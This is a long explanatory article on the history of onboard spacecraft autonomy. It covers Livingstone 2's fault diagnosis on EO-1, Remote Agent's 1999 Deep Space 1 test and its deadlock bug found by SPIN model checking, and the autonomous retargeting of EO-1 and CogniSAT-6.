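The 1996 design was meant to track several likely histories of the spacecraft at once. But according to *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, the first Livingstone gave a single minimal solution, while its successor, Livingstone 2, gives several hypotheses with their probabilities and revises them when new evidence arrives.

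The camera example shows why it helps to keep more than one diagnosis. A program that kept only the leading diagnosis would record the switch as tripped and resend the command. When the sensor still read "off", the program would need a new fault to explain the second reading. It would diagnose another trip, because the switch trips with probability 0.010 and the sensor freezes with probability 0.005. It could keep retrying until it reached a limit set by the engineers. A program that also kept the alternative history, in which the sensor froze at the start, could explain both readings with one fault.

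NASA's Ames Research Center wrote Livingstone 2 in C++ and uploaded it to the EO-1 satellite in 2004. The one-year project cost more than $500,000, according to Nextgov's *NASA software finds satellite problems* (2004). The program ran alongside the onboard software that scheduled images, and monitored two imaging instruments and the data recorder. SpaceNews reported that it radioed its analysis to mission control. It could not act on its diagnoses. Recovery would have required a second copy of the program, and EO-1 had little backup equipment for it to use.

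The team defined 17 simulated faults, and Hayden and colleagues count 16 as validated. In one test, the power supply to an instrument's cover failed and the cover did not respond to a command. Livingstone 2 attributed the problem to the power supply rather than the cover, because in its model a cover without power does not move. In two other tests, it began with two possible diagnoses, then discarded one when later readings contradicted it. The team had chosen faults within the scope of its own model, so these results provide little evidence about failures nobody had anticipated.

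Livingstone 2 went on to monitor routine operations for at least 143 days in total, while the satellite collected images about 15 times a day. No component within its scope failed during that time, but it raised two false alarms.

The first false alarm came in December 2004, when the satellite began collecting an image before it had finished transmitting data to the ground. Livingstone 2 could see the recorder's state change but did not receive the transmission commands that had caused it. The second came at the end of the longest run, 55 days. The processor was fully loaded, and the software that passed messages to Livingstone 2 fell behind. The notice that an instrument's motor had power reached it with a timestamp about 0.3 seconds earlier than the command to switch that power on. The reasoning was correct for the information it received, in both cases. (Hayden and colleagues' conclusion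 describes the 55-day run as having no false positives, but their own results table lists some at the end of it.)

### Timing, gradual faults and the effort of modelling

Livingstone's models don't specify how long a component takes to respond, so a reading taken too soon after a command can look like a failure. The first version had to wait until the whole system had settled before it could diagnose anything, which is a problem on a spacecraft that is always doing something. For Livingstone 2, engineers added modes for components in transition and a separate program that waited for the readings. Livingstone 2 could then diagnose one subsystem while another was still changing. On EO-1 the waits ranged from 8 to 40 seconds, partly because the processor was busy, which was too long for any fault that needed a response in milliseconds.

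Coarse values limit which equipment engineers can usefully model. The team left out EO-1's attitude control, power system and one instrument's cooler because their behaviour varies continuously. Gradual loss of performance is also hard to represent. If a pump slows a little each week, the reading stays "nominal" until it crosses a boundary, and Livingstone 2 could not predict that it would. Hayden and colleagues add that the system could not represent one failure causing another, such as a faulty regulator producing a pressure surge that breaks a valve downstream.

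Some components change mode without a command. A relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough, and a loose wire can regain contact by itself. Livingstone 2 did not support either case. It also could not infer the spacecraft's initial state from the sensors, so operators had to start it when the satellite was idle to avoid false alarms.

When a fault is absent from the model, the "unknown" mode lets Livingstone report that a component is behaving in a way that no listed mode explains, but Livingstone has no description of the fault from which to derive a repair. The model can also leave out a component's failures altogether. On Deep Space 1, engineers gave the power buses only a working mode because they judged a failure too unlikely and too deadly to be worth including. If a bus had failed, Livingstone would have had to look for an explanation among the other components.

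Modelling took effort even for a few instruments. When EO-1's autonomy software gained seven new activities, the Livingstone 2 team wanted to extend its model to cover them fully but lacked the resources. They made only minimal changes, partly, according to Hayden and colleagues, because they didn't want to spoil the experiment's good record. They also had to write software to extract commands from the satellite's stored sequences, because the diagnosis program would otherwise have received data on the commands' effects but not the commands themselves. EO-1 had been in orbit for almost four years when Livingstone 2 was added, but Chien and colleagues hoped that trained subsystem engineers would build such models during a spacecraft's design, when it is still possible to add the sensors and messages that diagnosis needs.

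### Why missions kept their rules

Kurien and Moreno (2010), in *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, drew on the experience of flying both versions of Livingstone. They reported that no spacecraft project had adopted the technology in operations or flown it in another experiment. As far as they knew, none had adopted any other model-based diagnosis system in operations either. Kurien and R-Moreno (2008), in *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis*, had traced this lack of adoption to a gap between what the software could do and what it was worth to a mission.

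They estimated the most that a perfect onboard system for diagnosis and repair could have contributed to a mission that had already flown, then considered what has to happen before a real system provides any of that value. They applied this analysis to the Mars Exploration Rovers. The approach is useful because onboard diagnosis helps only when a fault occurs, the model covers it, the existing rules would handle it worse, and waiting for Earth would harm the mission. EO-1 had no fault in 143 days, and a parked rover can usually wait for Earth without harm.

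Using a model also saves less engineering work than it appears to. Hayden and colleagues argue that one consistent model is easier to extend than a growing collection of rules, and they say that engineering effort limited how many rules EO-1 received. But they concede that nobody had demonstrated this advantage on a very large system. EO-1 also kept all its conventional fault protection beneath the autonomy software, so its engineers still had to write and test the rules. A mission that does the same has to develop both the model and the rules.

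Giving the program authority to carry out repairs would introduce another risk. On EO-1, a false alarm took up some of the operators' time. If Livingstone 2 had been able to make repairs, it could have reconfigured healthy equipment because a message arrived late. An incorrect rule can cause the same error, but engineers can read the rule and know in advance which commands it will send.

Ames began work on the Hybrid Diagnostic Engine, whose requirements included fixing the weaknesses found on EO-1. At MIT, Williams turned to model-based programming, in which engineers specify the states they want and the software finds the commands. His paper *Model-based Programming of Cooperating Explorers* presents this as a way to program long-lived systems in which software can observe and control devices only indirectly. His group's executive, Titan, combined model-based programming with Livingstone-style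 diagnosis and repair.

Small satellites offered a cheaper way to try such methods. *Managing Space System Anomalies Using First Principles Reasoning* describes experiments during the operation of Sapphire, a satellite launched in 2001. The model used in them covered both the spacecraft and its network of ground stations. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Spacecraft* presents a general diagnosis system and applies it to the nanosatellite SONATE to detect faults sooner than human operators would.

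Perseverance was still using threshold rules when its hard brakes occurred in 2023 and 2024. A diagnosis program could have traced them to the brakes' shared wiring if its model had included the wiring and how long a motor takes to slow down. But someone would have had to recognise beforehand that the wiring mattered, and Livingstone's models could not directly express the timing.

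## The 1999 flight test and its deadlock

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999, nearly seven months after launch. It worked for most of a day, then stopped issuing commands while the ion engine was firing. Three days after the failure, a shorter run covered the remaining tests.

### Objectives and scenarios

Deep Space 1 carried 12 new technologies, and the project required a formal list of validation objectives for each. Nayak and colleagues give the list for Remote Agent:

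- The planner had to make plans on board, reject low-priority goals that did not fit, replan after a failure, produce plans back to back, and accept new goals from Earth.
- The executive had to start the planning itself, run plans made on board or on Earth, obey low-level commands, recognise a failed plan, and maintain required conditions when something broke.
- Livingstone had to confirm that commands had worked, diagnose and repair faults, and accept corrections from Earth to its estimate of the spacecraft's state.

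The team wrote two scenarios to cover these objectives. A 12-hour run, meant to build confidence, would follow a plan made on Earth and leave the engine off. A six-day run would add onboard planning and about four days of thrust. In March 1999, the project told the team not to switch the camera off, because of concerns about thermal effects. It also limited the thrust to about 12 hours, to keep the spacecraft on track for an asteroid encounter in July. The team compressed the six-day run into two days. It had already planned to simulate a switch stuck on, so it made that fault last for the whole new scenario, which prevented Remote Agent from turning the camera off.

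The team simulated faults by feeding Remote Agent false sensor readings while the real equipment kept working. Remote Agent was also responsible for handling any real faults within its scope. It reacted slightly sooner than the conventional fault protection, which would shut Remote Agent down and take over if a fault persisted.

The project had set aside three weeks for the experiment, starting on 10 May. On 6 May, before Remote Agent had started, an anomaly put the spacecraft into safe mode. Recovery took about a week, and the project then took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid. With one week left, it agreed to skip the 12-hour run and go straight to the two-day scenario. Nayak and colleagues take this decision as strong evidence of the project's confidence in Remote Agent, though the lost time had also forced the project to choose between the two runs.

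### The first day

A telemetry packet confirmed the start at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The spacecraft was about 120 million kilometres away. The mission's chief engineer, Marc Rayman, wrote in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (1999) that radio signals took more than 13.5 minutes to make the round trip.

The planner alarmed the team almost at once. A display on the ground plotted the depth of the planner's search against the number of steps taken, so a search without backtracking drew a straight diagonal. In flight the line bent away from the diagonal because the planner was backtracking much more than it had in a ground test the day before. It still produced a correct plan. The team traced the extra backtracking to a file of asteroids that differed between the spacecraft and the ground computer, which had given the planner a slightly different problem to solve. Bernard and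 colleagues count this as evidence that the planner could handle late changes to its goals. They also admit that their own discomfort mirrored the objections of autonomy's critics.

Remote Agent then tried to turn off the camera, failed, and tried several more times before making a new plan that allowed for the camera's extra power use. It turned the spacecraft to each target asteroid and took the pictures without radio contact. Finally, it turned the spacecraft to the thrust direction, prepared the ion engine and started it. By then, Rayman reports, it had met at least 70 percent of its objectives.

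### An engine left running

Around 7:00 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not shut the engine down as planned. Telemetry quickly showed that Remote Agent was still running and had not abandoned its plan, and that the fault was more than a single missing command. The part that sent commands to the rest of the spacecraft had stopped. The ground display of the plan's progress was less helpful, because it could not handle missing telemetry packets and some of its conclusions were wrong.

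The spacecraft was healthy, and stopping the software at once could have destroyed the evidence, so the team decided not to disturb it while they investigated. They sent the executive several low-level commands to learn more about its state, and Rayman says some of them gave clues to the cause. Controllers stopped the experiment at 4:10 p.m., according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), nine hours after the team noticed the problem.

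When Remote Agent started the engine, it also issued a back-up command that eventually turned the engine off. This was probably the timer that ends thrusting after a maximum time, which Bernard and colleagues list among the executive's tasks. Because the command had gone out before the executive stalled, the stall could not block it.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) credits Remote Agent with providing all the clues to the fault, and quotes one of its developers as saying it listed possible reasons for the bug. The team's technical reports describe engineers working from telemetry and the responses to their commands. Livingstone modeled the spacecraft's hardware but not the executive program, so it could not diagnose a stalled executive.

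### A check, a gap and a wait

By late Tuesday afternoon, the team had found the error in the code that carries out plans. It was a race condition, an error that appears only when concurrent tasks run in a particular order. It caused a deadlock, in which two tasks each wait for the other.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, prints the faulty code with its names disguised. One task, here called A, waits for event 1, does some work and signals event 2. Another task, B, waits for event 2 and signals event 1. Each event has a counter that goes up with every signal. Before going to sleep, A compares the counter for event 1 with the value it last recorded. If the two differ, a signal arrived while A was busy, so A keeps working. Otherwise, A sleeps until the next signal.

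The counter protects A from missing a signal sent while it is working, but there is a gap between the comparison and the sleep. A signal wakes only a task that is already asleep, so one that arrives in the gap is lost. In this trace, which uses invented counter values, A has last recorded the value 5:

| Step | The order that works | The order that deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks the counter, finds 5 and decides to sleep | A checks the counter, finds 5 and decides to sleep |
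| 2 | A goes to sleep, waiting for event 1 | B signals event 1; the counter rises to 6, but A is not yet asleep |
| 3 | B signals event 1; the counter rises to 6 and A wakes | B goes to sleep, waiting for event 2 |
| 4 | B goes to sleep, waiting for event 2 | A goes to sleep on the strength of its check in step 1 |
| 5 | A records 6, does its work and signals event 2, which wakes B | Both tasks are asleep, and only A can wake B and only B can wake A |

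The fix is to put the check and the sleep inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the computer may not switch to another task. B can then signal only before the check, in which case A will read the new count, or after A has gone to sleep, in which case the signal will wake it.

The gap is so short that ordinary testing rarely hits it. According to JPL's release, the bug never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth, and Havelund and colleagues report more than 300 hours of system-level testing. If every run had carried the same risk, 3,000 clean runs would put that risk below about one in a thousand, with 95 percent confidence. The first run in space still failed. That may have been bad luck, but the order in which tasks run depends on everything else the computer is doing, and Havelund and colleagues say the testers had not anticipated flight conditions.

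The executive's own programming language should have prevented the error. Ron Garret, who led the executive's development at JPL and whom Bell interviews in *LISP in Space*, designed the language so that its structure would prevent race conditions and deadlocks. These guarantees covered only code that stayed within the language. An article in The New Stack, which readers quote in a forum thread started by Sharkey, reports that one of Garret's programmers had accidentally bypassed them by calling a lower-level Lisp function.

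### Six hours on Friday

The team wrote a patch. Overnight, in about ten hours, they also designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested it with the patch on a ground computer. On Wednesday they proposed the new run to the project.

The project accepted the new scenario but refused the patch because the team had not tested it enough. The project judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur within six hours, based on the same ground runs that had failed to reveal the bug. The risk was also tolerable because the team had prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives if the deadlock recurred. Garret's essay *Lisping at JPL* (2002) describes the team fixing the bug while Remote Agent was controlling the spacecraft. The team did find the bug and write a fix, but both runs used the original code.

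The second run began at 7:15 a.m. on Friday 21 May, and the team simulated three more faults. An electronics unit stopped responding, and Remote Agent restored it with a reset. A sensor then gave a false reading, and Livingstone correctly diagnosed a fault in the sensor rather than in the device it was measuring. Finally, a thruster stuck closed, and Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

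A fourth problem, this one real, occurred when Remote Agent began to start the ion engine. The message confirming a change in the engine's state was lost somewhere between the flight software and Remote Agent. Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence, which was the right response given the information it had, but its record of the engine's state was now wrong. The error did no harm and the run continued. Bernard and colleagues report that nobody found out why the message disappeared. Resending sensor values at regular intervals would have prevented the problem. The team had known of this weakness but considered fixing it beyond the scope of an experiment.

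JPL announced in June that the experiment had met 100 percent of its objectives, without mentioning the lost message. The claim is accurate for the objectives as the team had written them, because demonstrating a capability once was enough to meet each one. Remote Agent never finished a two-day plan, which none of the objectives required.

Accounts of how long Remote Agent was in control range from two days to a week. JPL counts 29 hours for the first run, which matches the recorded start on Monday and stop on Tuesday, and six hours for the second. Since the executive had stalled by 7:00 a.m. on Tuesday, it can have been directing the spacecraft for at most 20 of those 29 hours, or about 26 hours over both runs. The other figures count different things:

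- *Two days* is the planned length of the first run, which JPL advertised as a 48-hour test. NASA also uses it for the time the software ran, which covered parts of two calendar days.
- *Three days* is Garret's later figure. It fits only as a count of the dates on which Remote Agent ran: 17, 18 and 21 May.
- *A week* is the working week that contained both runs.

An appendix to the report by Bernard and colleagues lists the first run as 38 hours long, but it also gives the wrong day of the week for 18 May, so JPL's figure is safer to use.

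### The same error, two years earlier

In April and May 1997, while Remote Agent was still in development, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive. They used SPIN, a model checker, a program that examines every state a small model of the software can reach. When a state breaks a stated rule, SPIN prints the steps that led to it.

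Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a test run tries one of them. SPIN covers them all, skipping states it has already examined. The model still has to be small, because the number of states grows very quickly with each added task or variable.

Havelund and colleagues studied the executive's property locks, such as one that keeps the camera on during imaging. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model in Promela, SPIN's language, with only a few tasks and properties. Writing the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took about one more week. SPIN ran for 20 seconds or less on each version, exploring between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

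They checked two rules. Under the first, a task must release all its locks before it ends. Under the second, if a locked property stops being true, every task that relies on it must eventually stop. They wrote the second rule in temporal logic, which describes how conditions change over time:

□(property broken → ◇ tasks informed)

The square means "at every moment" and the diamond means "sooner or later".

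They found five errors with SPIN. One was a subtle violation of the first rule, three broke the second, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency that made some code run twice. In the first case, the programmers had made sure that an interrupted task would release its locks, but they had not protected the releasing code itself, so an interruption while that code ran could leave a lock in place permanently.

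One of the three violations of the second rule had the same form as the later flight bug. A monitoring task compared the locks with the spacecraft's actual state, then checked a counter for new events and went to sleep if there were none. If a property broke after this check but before the task slept, the task missed the signal and slept anyway. The researchers recommended putting the check and the wait in a critical section. A missing critical section caused the deadlock in flight two years later.

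The flight bug was in code that programmers wrote after the study had ended. Correcting the monitoring task had not prevented someone else from writing the same pattern again. Havelund and colleagues say they set out to evaluate the method and had neither the assignment nor the resources to check all of Remote Agent, whose formal qualification for flight relied on conventional testing.

Garret told Bell that the team had a formal proof that the executive's language kept its safety guarantees. If he meant the SPIN study, "proof" is too strong. The researchers built their model by simplifying the code informally, without showing that the model preserved every error, and they covered only some of the executive's core services. Finding no errors would have shown only that the model followed the rules they checked.

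### Finding the flight bug again

News of the failure reached the Ames group on Tuesday 18 May. On Friday the Remote Agent team gave the group the executive's source code, without saying where the error was, and challenged it to see how long formal methods would take to find the error. The group gave itself the weekend to do so, knowing only that the error involved communication between a planning process and an executive process.

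The group split into two. The first half read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday afternoon they passed these to the second half, explaining how the code was organised but not what they suspected. The second half wrote a small model in Java, which a translator called Java PathFinder turned into Promela for SPIN. The group had started building Java PathFinder after the 1997 study, to avoid the months of translation by hand. On Sunday morning SPIN reported a deadlock, the same one that had occurred in flight.

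The group called this a "clean room" experiment because they had no contact with the engineers who had debugged the flight. The test was less independent than the name suggests, because people in both halves of the group noticed that the code resembled the error from 1997. Havelund and colleagues say this greatly helped narrow the search. People reading the code had also reduced the executive to 700 lines before SPIN could check it. SPIN then confirmed their suspicion by producing an order of events that led to deadlock, which thousands of test runs had not done.

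The group made the model's event counter return to zero after 2, because real event counters can rise without limit, which would give SPIN endless states to explore. They had no proof that this kept every error in the model. They later built a tool that automatically replaced the counters with true-or-false statements, such as whether two counts are equal, and used a logic program to make sure the simpler version still covered everything the original could do. People still had to choose the statements, and a poor choice could make the result too vague to check.

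The two studies make a strong case for checking small, reusable pieces of concurrent code this way. Bernard and colleagues drew the same lesson. Their formal tests had concentrated on the spacecraft models and exercised the general reasoning programs only as a side effect. They argued that missions could share the cost of verifying those programs, since the programs would stay the same from one mission to the next. The case does not extend to all of Remote Agent, because nobody showed that SPIN could handle the whole system, and a model that assumed every message arrives could not have revealed Friday's problem.

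### Success or disaster

NASA made Remote Agent co-winner of its Software of the Year award for 1999. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called it "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster". He said the experiment was the only time an interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control, and the reason NASA had not flown an autonomous mission since.

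Calling Remote Agent "fully autonomous" overstates what it did, because conventional software still ran much of the spacecraft. Whether Garret's claim about what followed is true depends on what he means by an autonomous mission. If he means any spacecraft that plans for itself, EO-1 was a counterexample by 2004, eight years before his talk. If he means a single system that plans, executes and diagnoses on an interplanetary probe, neither EO-1 nor Perseverance is a counterexample. EO-1 stayed in Earth orbit, and Perseverance's planner only schedules activities that people supply.

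Some of the record supports him. In 2000, Bernard and colleagues expected an improved Livingstone to fly on two experimental vehicles, the X-34 and the X-37. Ten years later, Kurien and Moreno knew of no flight experiments with Livingstone beyond Deep Space 1 and EO-1.

His explanation of the cause is weaker. The project had cut Remote Agent down to a short experiment more than two years before the deadlock, and it let the unpatched program fly the spacecraft again three days after the deadlock. If the experiment had turned NASA against onboard planning, the agency probably would not have put a planner in charge of EO-1's observations within five years. Kurien and R-Moreno instead attributed the lack of interest in model-based diagnosis to how little it offered missions for its cost. That would also explain why NASA went on to adopt planning and other functions separately.

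The experiment may still have hardened some managers against systems like Remote Agent, but Garret is a single witness with a stake in the outcome, and he told Bell that his memory of the failure was fairly fuzzy. In the same interview, he described causes of the project's failure that predated the flight. Four teams from three institutions had built the system, with nobody really in charge of integrating it. Operations staff had little reason to welcome software meant to replace them. Garret also thought his own bluntness toward experienced spacecraft engineers had probably contributed as much as anything else.

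## Detecting events from orbit and retargeting: Earth Observing-1

Five years after Remote Agent flew, NASA put another onboard planner in charge of observations on EO-1, a satellite it had launched to test new cameras. The planner was part of the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), software built by JPL and its partners, and it stayed in use longer than Remote Agent had. Like Remote Agent, ASE pursued goals that people gave it, but it could also add a goal when its software found something of interest in a picture.

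EO-1 circled the Earth at an altitude of 705 kilometres, on a path that repeated every 16 days. ASE used Hyperion, a camera that split light into 220 narrow bands, from visible blue to the infrared, and resolved details 30 metres across.

### From one image to the next

Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005) explain the experiment in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* with the example of Mount Etna in Italy. People on Earth send up a list of targets that includes the volcano, and the onboard planner, CASPER, schedules an image of it. Hyperion typically takes about eight seconds to record the scene, and EO-1's instruments together add more than 20 gigabits to the onboard recorder. The computer reads part of this data back into memory, and a classifier, which sorts pixels into categories, looks for hot ones.

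If the classifier finds fresh lava, the software adds a goal to photograph Etna again. CASPER takes tens of minutes to fit the goal into its plan. The executive, SCL (Spacecraft Command Language), then turns the plan into commands, and the satellite takes the second image on a later pass. If Etna is quiet, the software can discard the first image and try the next target on the list.

Scientists had previously chosen scenes 7 to 14 days before the satellite flew over them. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* says ASE cut the time needed to react to an event from several days to several hours. The orbit then limited how soon EO-1 could observe a site, because it had a good view of any given place at least ten times in 16 days, half of them at night, or about once every 38 hours. Its ground tracks were closer together near the poles, so the wait was shorter at a place like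 Mount Erebus in Antarctica, where the software detected a lava lake.

News of an event could reach Earth before the second image. The software could write a summary of up to 20 kilobytes, the most that controllers could be sure of receiving at every radio contact. Contacts came about every three hours.

EO-1 could retarget only to a follow-up scene that controllers had specified and uploaded before the classifier ran. They also had to upload a table of overflight times and pointing angles calculated on the ground. Scientists wanted to request images on the next five passes, or until an eruption ended, but later passes are harder to predict. Two weeks ahead, the predicted time could be off by two seconds, a quarter of an eight-second scene. The scenarios in use in 2005 therefore included only one follow-up, on the next pass.

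### Classifying pixels with thresholds

EO-1's processor was too slow to examine all 220 bands, so the classifiers used 12, and cloud detection used six of those. Most classifiers compared the brightness in certain bands, or the ratio between bands, with a threshold.

| Classifier | Developer | What it used | What could trigger a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Brightness in six bands | Too much of the scene under cloud |
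| Heat | JPL | Peaks in the infrared bands, with separate versions for day and night | More hot pixels than in an earlier image |
| Flood | University of Arizona | Ratios between several bands | More water pixels than in an earlier image |
| Snow, water, ice and land | Arizona State University | Six bands | A change in the share of ice |

To follow the freezing of Round Lake in Minnesota, for example, the software calculated ice / (ice + water) from the pixel counts. If 900 of 1,000 lake pixels are ice, the ratio is 0.9, and a drop to 0.3 on a later pass means that the lake is thawing. (These counts are invented.)

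Volcanic activity usually filled only 5 to 30 pixels of a 256-by-1,024-pixel image. Chien and colleagues calculated that sending only those pixels, with their positions and a few key bands, would reduce the data by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

The counts depend on the labels, and in ground tests clouds or heavy smoke could make the flood classifier fail. Scientists wrote the first classifiers by inspecting Hyperion images themselves, which took considerable effort, so the team also tried machine learning. An automatic search for the best band ratio did about as well as the experts' classifier. A support vector machine, which learns a boundary between categories from labelled examples, did as well or better.

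The flight tests required the satellite to act correctly on a classifier's result, but set no limit on how often the result could be wrong. Their success is evidence that the loop from detection to retargeting worked, but it gives little indication of how many eruptions or floods the classifiers missed.

### A plan under constant repair

CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning) keeps a working plan and fixes it through a method called iterative repair. A new goal, or an unexpected change in the satellite's state, can create conflicts, where the plan breaks a constraint. For example, two activities might together need more power than the satellite has. CASPER picks one conflict and removes it by moving, adding or deleting an activity, expanding an activity into detailed steps, or collapsing those steps again. It repeats this until no conflicts remain.

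In this invented example, the recorder has room for two images. The plan is to photograph a lake at 09:00 and a forest at 10:40, then transmit both images to Earth at 12:20, which empties the recorder. The new goal is to photograph a volcano at 11:30, when the satellite passes over it.

| Repair | Conflict | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The volcano goal has no detailed steps | Expand it into a turn starting at 11:10, an image at 11:30 and a turn back |
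| 2 | The recorder would have to hold three images | Add a transmission from 11:05 to 11:15, while a ground station is in view |
| 3 | The new transmission overlaps the turn | Start the turn at 11:15 |

The plan then has no conflicts. In the second repair, CASPER could have deleted the forest image instead. Weighted rules of thumb guide such choices. One repair can cause another conflict, as the added transmission did here. This kind of search may not find the best plan, and in hard cases it may not find a valid one, but it has the advantage of leaving most of the existing plan unchanged.

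Remote Agent's planner had to find a complete plan before the executive could start on it, so when a plan failed, the spacecraft had to wait while the planner searched again. CASPER was not fast either, but the satellite could still follow the rest of the plan while CASPER repaired one part.

Working on a plan piece by piece also saved memory. A week on EO-1 involved about 100 observations, which expanded into some 7,800 activities. Chien and colleagues estimated that a fully detailed plan for the week would need 224 megabytes, but CASPER was allowed only 32. CASPER therefore planned only about the next six hours in detail, which took about 16 megabytes. It kept the rest of the week in outline and deleted activities once they were over.

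CASPER also checked its predictions against readings from the satellite. For example, the instruments often recorded for a few seconds longer than planned, which left less free space on the recorder than CASPER had predicted. CASPER then replaced its prediction with the actual figure, and if a later image no longer fitted, it treated that as another conflict to repair.

Engineers needed to know afterward why the plan had changed. Each telemetry packet from CASPER could hold only 248 bytes, so CASPER recorded the conflict and the chosen repair but not the alternatives. The team could replay the planner's decisions on a ground computer if they had a record of every change and could reproduce the planner's starting conditions.

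The ground team continued to manage the momentum of EO-1's reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite, because having three wheels instead of four made this task very complicated.

### SCL and the timing of commands

SCL expands the activities in CASPER's plan using scripts that engineers write in an English-like language, and responds within seconds. It also has rules that react to events, including one that switches off an instrument that has been on for too long. As one of several layers of safety, SCL checks that the satellite is ready before it sends a command.

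On the first flights, the instruments received the command to start recording several seconds after SCL issued it, a serious delay for an eight-second image. Ground tests had not shown the delay because they used simulated instruments. The delay was constant, so the team corrected it by having SCL issue the command earlier.

Readings from the satellite also reached SCL too slowly for it to make every planned check. Engineers removed several checks for some time-critical commands. JPL acknowledges that SCL then sent those commands much as an ordinary command sequence would.

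### When onboard control began

Some accounts say that ASE began operating in 2003 and others say January 2004. The difference depends on what counts as the start:

- In March 2003, the satellite ran cloud detection on board.
- In July 2003, it carried out commands that CASPER had generated on the ground.
- In October 2003, ASE took a calibration image and transmitted it to Earth autonomously.
- On 8 January 2004, it passed its first validation test, which involved taking and transmitting a science image.
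- On 17 March 2004, it passed its first test of retargeting based on what a classifier had found.

The best dates are October 2003 for the start of onboard control and January 2004 for the start of autonomous science observations. JPL declared the software validated in May 2004, after five successful tests each of taking an image, transmitting data, deciding what data to keep, and retargeting. When the satellite was supposed to delete cloudy images, the team replaced the delete command with a dummy command so they could receive the images and check the decision.

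JPL gives two dates for when ASE became EO-1's main operations system, November 2004 and January 2005. ASE began running around the clock in January 2005. NASA retired the satellite in spring 2017.

### Data, money and faults

By August 2005, ASE had made more than 3,000 further observations. JPL's figures for the data saved compare full images with what the satellite sent after processing them on board:

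| Subject | Data acquired | Data sent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 33,750 MB | 294 MB | 115 times |
| Ice | 38,100 MB | 304 MB | 125 times |
| Floods | 25,500 MB | 239 MB | 106 times |
| Total | 97,350 MB | 837 MB | 116 times |

JPL says this increased the science return per unit of data transmitted more than a hundredfold. That is fair if a scientist wants only the lava's position and temperature, but a few hot pixels don't help someone who later wants to study the surrounding forest. JPL also estimated that the extra science was worth $21.6 million a year, by pricing an image at $1,000 and assuming a tenfold gain. But that gain did not come from extra images, so the figure does not show what anyone would have paid.

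The savings on operations are easier to believe. The mission's yearly cost was to fall from $3.6 million in fiscal year 2005 to $1.6 million in 2006, and its manager attributed about $1 million of the reduction to ASE. JPL's report dates from about August 2005, before fiscal year 2006 began, so the lower figure was presumably a budget. The software also made plans easier to change. When equipment faults disabled two ground stations that handled more than half of the satellite's usual contacts, the team could produce new schedules within hours.

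ASE had about 25 anomalies in its first 22 months, and the mission lost images in four of them. Errors in the models of the spacecraft were the most common cause, as they had been for Remote Agent's planner. Others came from programming mistakes, or from controllers' commands that changed the satellite's state without updating the planner's record of it. Anomalies were more frequent after each new version of the software. JPL points out that the team had built ASE as an experiment and had not tested it as fully as software meant for round-the-clock use.

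According to the final totals on JPL's project page, EO-1 took 67,104 images, and its software ran 1,470 science scenarios, in which a classifier examined an image. The classifier made a positive detection in 257 of them. JPL had already counted about 300 cases of onboard retargeting by August 2005, so that figure probably includes runs in which the classifier found nothing. On either count, reacting to events was a small part of the software's work for the mission, most of which was routine scheduling.

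### Alerts from other sensors

Another 5,971 of EO-1's images came from the sensorweb, a network in which data from one sensor prompts another to make an observation. The first sensor can be on a satellite, on an aircraft, on the ground or at sea. The sensorweb produced 23 times as many images as the onboard classifiers produced positive results. This is partly because Hyperion's images covered a strip only 7.7 kilometres wide, so EO-1 was unlikely to come across a new fire or flood by itself. A satellite with a wide view could find one, and EO-1 could then take the detailed picture.

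CASPER also flew on IPEX, a small satellite launched in December 2013, where it scheduled onboard image processing. Satellites of this size have since gained far more computing power. According to JPL, one demanding analysis of Hyperion data took hours on EO-1, while a neural network on a modern AI chip can process an image in tens of seconds or less.

CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite launched in March 2024, carries such a chip. JPL (2025) reports running classifiers for cloud, surface water and heat on board more than 30 times. On 2 November 2024, one classifier labelled 21 percent of an area near Valencia, Spain, as flooded. The satellite's camera barely reaches the infrared, which is a disadvantage compared with EO-1. JPL warns that without longer wavelengths, a classifier can mistake plants' strong near-infrared reflection for heat.

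### Looking ahead for clear sky

EO-1 could discard a cloudy image only after taking it. JPL argued that replacing cloudy images would double the number of useful ones, because clouds hide more than half of the surface at middle latitudes. That holds if the radio link limits how many images the satellite can send and it can keep taking images until it has enough clear ones. If the limit is the number of images it can take, a replacement is as likely to be cloudy as the original was.

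JPL's dynamic targeting avoids wasted images by examining the ground ahead before the satellite reaches it. *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works on a satellite with only one camera. CogniSAT-6 tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs the ground it will soon pass over. From an altitude of 500 kilometres, this gives it 60 to 90 seconds to choose a target and point the camera back down.

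While the satellite is turning, a neural network marks the clouds in the picture. The software averages the marks along the direction of flight to get one row of numbers across the track, then finds the clearest stretch as wide as the camera's view. Suppose the row reads 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, where 1 means complete cloud, and the camera covers three positions. The four stretches add up to 1.9, 1.1, 0.6 and 1.1, so the software chooses the third. A table prepared on the ground gives the angle by which the satellite must roll sideways to point the camera at it.

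The Earth turns during the wait, moving the ground at the equator up to 42 kilometres east in 90 seconds, so the angles in the table include a correction. The camera reads its colour bands one after another, and at a steep viewing angle of 50 degrees they no longer lined up, which interfered with the first cloud classifier. The team switched to a classifier that needs only a single broad band.

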